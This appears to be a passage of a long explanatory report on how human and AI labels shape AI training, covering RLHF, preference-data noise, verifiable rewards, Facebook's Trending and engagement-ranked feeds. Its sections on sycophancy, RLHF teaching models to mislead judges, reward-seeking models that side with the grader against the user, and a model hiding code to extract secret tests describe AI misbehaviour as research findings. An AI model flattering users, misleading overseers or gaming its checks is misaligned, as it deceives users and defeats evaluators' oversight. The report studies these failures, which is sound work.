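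Selecting models by measured differences works better than selecting them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models chosen for diversity with equally capable panels. On each of the ten tests, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers, with reductions of 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. On the test with the largest reduction, they also gave slightly fewer right answers because they left more questions unanswered.

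Shared errors are also a problem when one model grades another, because the grader accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

A developer who replaces a varied group of people with several language models may therefore get more labels but fewer independent opinions. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

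### Human raters who use AI

Some developers may already have mixed panels without knowing it. OpenAI pays contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and forbids them to use AI for the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies supplying these contractors have dismissed several for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Cox draws on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, and gives no figure for how common the practice is, although one contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.

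Even a little copying can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose three raters choose between two replies, and each is independently right 80% of the time. Their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If two of them instead paste in the same chatbot's answer, that answer always wins. If the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, the majority is now right only 80% of the time. The usual statistics would not reveal the problem, because the two matching votes look like agreement.

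Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. The way voting works partly supports that view, because honest raters can outvote one saboteur whose errors are unlike anyone else's. But many people who consult the same chatbot will repeat its errors, which makes those errors harder to outvote.

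### Testing a data set for shared errors

A developer can find out how much shared error of this kind a data set contains by asking people with different knowledge to relabel a sample, working separately and without seeing the original labels. The right people depend on the data: British readers for posts with British slang, speakers of AAE for tweets in AAE, or people who have read the whole conversation for messages taken from one.

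Posts on which all the original annotators agreed are especially useful for testing whether annotators share mistakes. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1.5% of their unanimous labels are wrong, so well-informed judges would overturn about 3 in 200. If all three are wrong together on 10% of posts and their other mistakes are unrelated, about 14% of their unanimous labels are wrong, and the judges would overturn about 28 in 200.

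The sample should include posts that no program has flagged as suspicious, since the ImageNet experts found many problems among unflagged pictures. It also needs enough examples of each kind of post that might be misjudged. If 2% of the posts are in a particular dialect, a random sample of 200 would include only about four of them, so the developer should sample that dialect separately. The new judges also need enough time to judge carefully. The ImageNet experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each picture, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and looked up categories they didn't know.

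One partial test for shared errors among AI labellers needs no human labels. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so two models that consistently took "muppet" for an insult would pass.

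New human judges can also share a blind spot with the original annotators. When the two groups disagree, the new judges' reasons can show whether they have found a mistake, such as a misread "muppet", or are less bothered by rudeness.

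## Can people train a system on work they cannot check?

Relabelling a sample works only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A reader who knows British slang can correct a mistaken "muppet" label in seconds, but few people can spot a subtle fault in a long program, or in a summary of a report they haven't read. Developers train chatbots on such work anyway, by asking people which of two outputs is better. When raters can't tell which is better, training rewards the one that looks better to them.

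### Training that searches for approval

A classifier that copies labels repeats its annotators' mistakes on the comments it receives. A chatbot trained with RLHF itself produces the replies that the reward model scores, including kinds that no annotator saw. If the reward model overrates some type of reply, training makes the chatbot produce more of it.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a lopsided cake and asks for an honest opinion. The chatbot calls the cake perfect 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply above all the others. The simplest kind of search is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a program generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If the program generates 32 replies, the user gets the flattering one 28% of the time. If it generates 500, the user gets it over 99% of the time.

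RLHF gets a similar result by changing the chatbot itself. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training ideally ends with

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward model's score. Say the flattering reply leads the others by one point, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it. With β at 0.5, its share rises from 1% to 7%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99%, although more than a quarter of raters would have chosen the honest reply.

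### Noise in preference data

Public collections of preference data contain many doubtful labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many:

| Data set | Who supplied the labels | Examples | Share flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
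| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

They used Cleanlab, a program based on Northcutt and colleagues' method of flagging labels to which a model gives a low probability. A flagged label may still be correct, as many in those test sets were. The format of the data may explain part of the gap between HelpSteer and HH-RLHF. HelpSteer's annotators scored single replies, while HH-RLHF's picked the better of two, so a decent reply in HH-RLHF can be labelled the loser because the other was better. Such labels would be hard to predict for a program that evaluates each reply alone.

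Other flags may mark real differences of opinion. A later paper from the same group, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), contrasts two pairs of replies. In the first, a user wants to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one reply moves it to 2 p.m., so nearly all annotators will choose the other reply. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other sympathy, and annotators could reasonably choose either.

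Random errors in labels do limited damage by themselves. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B, and random errors flip 39% of the labels. Then 57% of the labels still favour A (0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.39). The reward model's lead for A shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.27, and measuring it takes many more comparisons, but A still ranks first. If most raters favour flattering replies, however, extra comparisons only make the wrong ranking more certain.

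The damage also depends on which replies the reward model misjudges. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about this for a simplified model with a single prompt. A wrong score generally does little harm if it is still below the average score of the chatbot's current replies, because training doesn't favour that reply. Underrating a mediocre reply can even speed up learning, by stopping the chatbot from settling on it. The harm comes from overrating a bad reply.

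Errors on replies that the chatbot hardly ever produces also have little effect, but only for a limited amount of training. The proof requires those replies to be rarer the longer training lasts. So the result doesn't rule out the cake example, where the flattering reply takes over. Shang and colleagues also tried measures of reward models that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted a chatbot's quality after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though they sometimes still predicted it poorly.

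### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument if the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

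To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to record how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

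The reward model behind Claude 2 often scored persuasive falsehoods above the truth. It was tested on 266 misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive reply that endorsed it and replies that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. The test was severe, because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

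Sharma and colleagues then instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge had chosen. Even so, the reward model's choices were more truthful than the model's replies without selection. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

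Newer evidence also suggests that raters are only part of the cause. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate, since a user who is right deserves agreement. But when users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

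Even a lean of 10.6 points could make flattery much more common. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.36 points in a reward model. If every flattering reply had that lead, flattery would rise from 1% of replies to 26% under the formula above with β at 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if every rater chose well, a data set full of users who are right can teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

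OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

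The new model had done well in tests before release, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' ratings, which it later called the wrong decision. Its account is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the case shows that a company that uses people's approval both to train a model and to test it can miss a fault at both stages.

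### Persuasive wrong answers

A wrong answer with a convincing argument is harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such answers more common. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers and 10 computing students judged the programs, in both cases using outputs from before and after RLHF. The judges could read the story or run the program, but they had little time. They earned more when they were right.

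The judges approved the models' outputs more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Time per item | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on earlier judges' verdicts | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
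| Stories, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

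The training set-up had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Since the model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's arguments.

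The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both the model and its grader whole stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't return. They lacked the computing power to separate the other causes. They also found that the program had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or rerun the human evaluation.

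Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they argue that this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF does so. Their results support this. Wen and colleagues' figures are better read as describing an extreme case, in which nobody involved in training can compare an answer with the evidence. In the repaired version, the grader could make that comparison, and training improved the answers.

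### Models that track the grader

A system can discover by trial and error what raters approve of. A more capable one can also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took copies of a model saved at different points in a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents. In one version's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued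 honesty. The other version's documents reversed those preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later copies also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

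Some copies also mentioned the grader in their written reasoning. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user. In a separate experiment, the team tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards what the grader was said to reward was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

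These copies had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The tests covered only coding, where a model has most reason to expect automatic tests. The invented documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early copy keep its promises more often. The rise over the training run is still worrying for anyone who relies on human raters, because a model that anticipates its grader can learn what the grader doesn't check. It would also do well on any evaluation it recognised as one. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a model followed the user's wishes in a test of reward-seeking because it expected graders to reward that.

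### When a program can check the answer

All these failures depend on a difference between what the grader approves and what is correct. For some tasks, developers can remove most of that difference with an *independent check*, a test of the output that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known solution, or run code to test whether it works. Developers call the resulting scores *verifiable rewards*.

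DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned largely in this way. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its reward was a score for the right answer plus a tenth of a score for the right format. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt gets the value

(reward − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

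Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each right attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, all eight values are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

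The search that made rare flattering replies more common now does the same for rare correct ones. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and each success makes the next more likely, without anyone having to show it the solution. DeepSeek's researchers decided against a learned reward model because they found that it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes them. People still shaped the system. They started it from thousands of long worked solutions and rewarded it for keeping to one language. That reward made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

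With a check of this kind, the trainers' own ability no longer limits the system. One example involves two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent, but nobody could prove it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this statement, known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

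No annotator could have supplied that proof as a training example, because nobody had one. Accepting it doesn't depend on an expert finding the argument persuasive, since Lean rejects an argument with a gap in it even if it is convincing. The proof shows that people can confirm a result they were unable to produce, but it doesn't show how much verifiable rewards contributed to the two companies' models.

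### What a check leaves out

A check covers only what its designers put into it. Suppose a program has to identify leap years, and the tests are 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes both tests and gets the full reward, although it would wrongly accept 1900. A program that accepts only 2024 gets the full reward too. Shang and colleagues point out that tests of code are always incomplete in this way, and that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and are sometimes based on a misreading of the final answer. A model can therefore get the full reward for an answer it guessed correctly.

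Rewarding partly correct answers doesn't necessarily help. In some experiments, it could hold training back when the model was much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones, because the model got stuck on answers that earned only the partial reward. DeepSeek's team gave up on scoring individual steps because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, or to judge whether one was right.

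A capable model may also try to defeat the check. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but somebody still has to translate the question into the checker's language. If the formal definition of a "short series" of operations accidentally allowed only ten, the formal version of VP ≠ VNP would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the original problem remained unsolved. Human experts still have to judge whether the definitions match the original problem, though this takes far less work than checking a whole proof.

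### Helping people to check

Programs cannot check most of what people ask chatbots to write, because no program can establish whether an introduction is clear or a piece of advice is wise. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models learned well from weaker models' labels on some tasks but poorly when trained as reward models. Researchers therefore also try to make the raters more capable.

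A second model can write a critique for the rater. The critique helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. A rater who would never have thought of testing the leap-year program on 1900 can do it in seconds once the critique suggests it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge may reach the right answer without reading all the evidence.

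Wen and colleagues cite studies in which AI critics helped catch bugs in AI-written code and debate led judges to more truthful answers. But they note that most such studies hadn't tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with. Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques was an exception. An AI critic can also miss an error for the same reason the writer made it, as the overlap in language models' errors suggests. Debate fails in the same way if neither side notices the mistake that matters.

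Another approach is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an AI grader applies to each output. Developers can produce rubrics cheaply by asking a language model to write them, but the choice of criteria affects how the trained model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, compared with rubrics that played those values down. They had chosen values likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

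In a September 2026 study, Meta AI researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers, had a model write a replacement, and had AI graders compare it with the original. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the graders preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. Length doesn't explain the result, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), because the models had to stay within about 15% of the original's word count. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section first, the graders preferred the AI version every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency, and they penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose.

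To fix this, the team revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the model's. Over seven rounds on a small set of examples, the expert's score minus the model's rose from an average of −4.2 to +2.76. The researchers then trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the new rubrics. In blind comparisons on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1. Its encyclopedia articles improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where the human article scores 10. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 on the same scale.

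Novaknown counts 38 human judgements, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers. These judgements are fairly good evidence that the training improved the model's writing, but they compare the model only with an earlier version of itself. The other scores come from AI graders using the team's own rubrics, which the team admits may favour its model. The researchers also assumed that the expert's version was always better than the model's, so whenever the model's version scored higher, they treated that as a fault in the rubric. Their rubrics would therefore be of little use for recognising a section that really was better than the expert's.

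## What automated news selection shows

No program can check whether a story deserves a place on the front page, and editors seldom write down how they decide. Facebook handed part of that decision to software in January 2014, when it launched Trending, a short list of topics beside each user's feed. A team of journalists worked on the list until Facebook dismissed them in August 2016. Within days, the list carried a false story. The evidence supports a narrower lesson than the popular account, in which the journalists had been training a machine that then failed without them.

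### The journalists behind Trending

Trending's algorithm queued subjects that many more people were posting about than a short time before. From July 2014, contractors worked through the queue. Gizmodo's *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?*, based on interviews with five of them, describes the routine. A curator identified the event behind a topic, wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary, and picked an article to go with it. The usual target was 20 topics a day. Curators could also remove a topic.

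One of the five said there was "no real standard for measuring what qualified as news", so the choice was up to the curator. Facebook did have written rules by 2016. According to *Information About Trending Topics* (Osofsky, 2016), curators had to confirm that a topic was tied to a real event and base its description on reporting by at least three outlets from a list of over a thousand. They also checked ten major news sites and rated a topic "national" if it led five of them and "major" if it led all ten. Curators therefore judged importance partly by what other editors had put at the top of their pages.

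Facebook and its former curators gave different accounts of how many queued topics were junk. Osofsky, a Facebook vice-president, wrote that reviewers rejected about 40% of topics. One former curator told Slate (2016) that only about 20 in every 50 matched a real news event, and another recalled four or five rejections for each acceptance. A source told Quartz that a curator removed hundreds of topics in an eight-hour shift and approved 20 to 25, a rejection rate of roughly 90% or more. Rejected topics could return to the queue within a day, so some of these figures may include the same topic several times.

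### The allegations of bias

In May 2016 Gizmodo published a former curator's allegation that colleagues had kept conservative topics off Facebook's list of trending topics. The five people Gizmodo had interviewed earlier had seen no sign of this. The chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee asked for an explanation. Facebook (2016) replied on 23 May that it had examined more than 3,000 recent decisions and found that reviewers had accepted liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates, though it couldn't rule out isolated misconduct.

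Facebook was investigating itself, and equal acceptance rates would show fairness only if the same share of conservative and liberal topics were real news. If 60% of the conservative topics and 50% of the liberal ones were real news, reviewers who accepted 50% of each would have rejected at least one in six of the conservative topics that were real news.

Facebook did acknowledge that one of its rules may have delayed or blocked stories that major outlets weren't covering, without any reviewer intending it. Until July 2015, reviewers could not accept a topic unless its first 12 posts included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account.

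Facebook responded by reducing its reliance on outside news judgement. It said it would drop its lists of outlets. It also abolished a rule that let reviewers set aside a topic from an "unreliable" source, because the rule gave them more discretion than the company intended.

### The dismissal and the false story

On Friday 26 August, Facebook dismissed the curators. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* put their number at 15 to 18, and Lichterman (2016), at Harvard's Nieman Lab, later put it at 26. Facebook's announcement that day, *Search FYI*, described the change as a way to cover more topics in more countries. People would no longer write descriptions but would still confirm that each topic was tied to a real event.

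By Sunday, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. In an apology quoted by The Washington Times (2016), Facebook said the people on its review team had accepted the topic "thinking it was a real-world topic".

The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* reports that the newspaper checked four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September and found five trending stories that were plainly fake and three that were badly inaccurate. One, from a satirical site, claimed that the new iPhone had magical powers. The newspaper probably missed some hoaxes, since each user saw a different list. It also had no matching count from before the editors were fired, so the audit doesn't show how many more hoaxes the new system let through than the old one.

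Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (January 2017) explained that an algorithm chose the topics, a team reviewed them, and users' reports of fake news helped keep hoaxes out. The company closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, said this was because it had reached only five countries, produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, and seemed less and less useful to the people who saw it.

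### Did the curators train the algorithm?

The idea that the curators trained the algorithm comes largely from the curators themselves. Almost all those Gizmodo interviewed had come to believe they were there to train the software that would replace them. Quartz went further, writing that the algorithm had very likely recorded their biases and might amplify them.

Neither account includes evidence that engineers fed the curators' decisions into a learning program. Facebook said it had adjusted the algorithm to choose more accurate topic names, but engineers can make such adjustments by hand. The three former curators who spoke to Slate had no direct contact with the engineers. They expected the software to improve, but one who had worked there for nearly a year said, "I didn't notice a change at all."

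Slate also reports that the algorithm was apparently the same before and after the dismissals. If so, only the reviewers of its suggestions and the rules they followed changed that weekend. The Kelly story therefore isn't evidence that a machine had learned editors' judgement badly, because nobody has shown that the algorithm was trained to reproduce it.

Even if Facebook had trained a model on the curators' decisions, those decisions would have been poor labels for truth or importance. Curators set aside topics that matched no real event, duplicated another topic, were more than two days old, or didn't yet have enough sources. A report of a factory fire might be rejected at nine o'clock and accepted at noon, once more outlets had confirmed it. A model given only the topic and the decision could not have told that the fire was equally real at both times.

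### What the new rule left out

According to The Washington Post, the new reviewers had to accept a topic if it came with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. They no longer checked the article the algorithm had chosen. The Kelly story passed because enough pages repeated it.

Counting articles works only if their publishers check the facts separately. If two sites copy a third, the three articles are no better evidence than one. Similarly, raters who all paste in the same chatbot's answer supply only one opinion.

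An experienced journalist would probably have looked at the publisher, a site called Endingthefed.com, and wondered why Fox News and its rivals had no such report. Facebook's rules had once included part of that judgement, in the list of outlets and the test for unreliable sources. But the rules never fully explained what made a source unreliable, and Facebook removed the test because applying it took discretion. Under the older guidelines, quoted in The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click*, curators already had to assume that a topic was a real event until proven otherwise. The journalists had been making up for that lenient rule with knowledge it didn't contain.

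The working arrangements also made that knowledge hard to pass on. An essay on the academic blog Social Media Collective argues that Facebook treated news as an information-processing problem. Facebook split the work into small, repetitive tasks and gave curators quotas, but little chance to build shared experience or discuss difficult cases. The essay's author suspected that few of the curators' insights reached the algorithm's designers. To teach software editorial judgement, a company would at least need to record why editors rejected stories, and Trending's history gives little sign that Facebook did this.

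### When every click is a label

Trending employed people to judge news, but most social media feeds learn from readers who don't know they are judging anything. A platform can't ask its users about every post, so it relies on *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent reading. A click counts as a label meaning "show me more of this", even if the reader clicked in disbelief.

The platform trains a model to predict these reactions and ranks posts by a weighted total. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, note that X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Using only those two reactions, the score would be

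score = P(like) + 27 × P(reply)

Suppose a ranking system counts a reply 27 times as much as a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a report on bus fares and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, the report scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. If the same user has a 2% chance of liking an insulting post about bus passengers and a 2% chance of replying angrily, the post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56. The insulting post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the report.

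*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while hiding them. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

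These were some of the differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) of the newest-first feed:

| What participants reported | Personalised feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Political one-sidedness of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader's own view of the other side | −0.17 |
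| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the personalised feed, so the ranking succeeded at what its labels measured. For political tweets, that differed from what people said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that learned from considered answers instead of clicks might therefore satisfy its users while showing them less of what their opponents think. This result is limited because the pool of tweets was small and the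 engagement ranking had already selected about half of it. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with each user's stated values. The values in posts from accounts a user followed correlated at 0.30 with the user's own, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

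Replies may help to explain this. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that didn't, perhaps because they were arguing. A model that treats arguing as a sign of interest would show them more posts they disagree with. The researchers caution that they haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

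### Summaries and answers

Newer systems also rewrite the news. Apple's iPhone software began combining news alerts into short AI summaries in 2024. That December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC, which had not reported this, complained. Further errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of a darts championship before the final. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

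In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a much larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, for example because a cited page didn't support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. The graders worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, though many of the faults were ones anyone could check.

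A 2026 test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had better results. The testers put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

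This doesn't establish that the faults the broadcasters found have gone, because recognising a false premise is a different task from answering an ordinary question with accurate details and sources. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy. Readers may not notice these failures, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

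### Which errors come from the trainers?

The angry posts in Twitter's feed are the clearest case here of a system reproducing something from its human labels. Even in this case, the readers made no mistake by replying to posts that annoyed them. The company decided to treat a reply as a sign that they wanted more such posts.

Apple's false alert has no such link to the people who labelled the training data. The BBC's headlines were correct, so the error arose when the software summarised them. This could have happened without any annotator believing that Mangione shot himself. Raters could still have contributed indirectly, for instance by preferring short, confident summaries to vague ones, but nothing in the episode shows that they did.

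An assistant that answers questions about the news can go wrong in more places, because it usually searches for pages, chooses some of them and writes an answer. In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. The assistant could have failed to search, found an old page, or ignored a new one in favour of what it had learned in pretraining. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a problem that could come from the search results or from the way a model weighs them.

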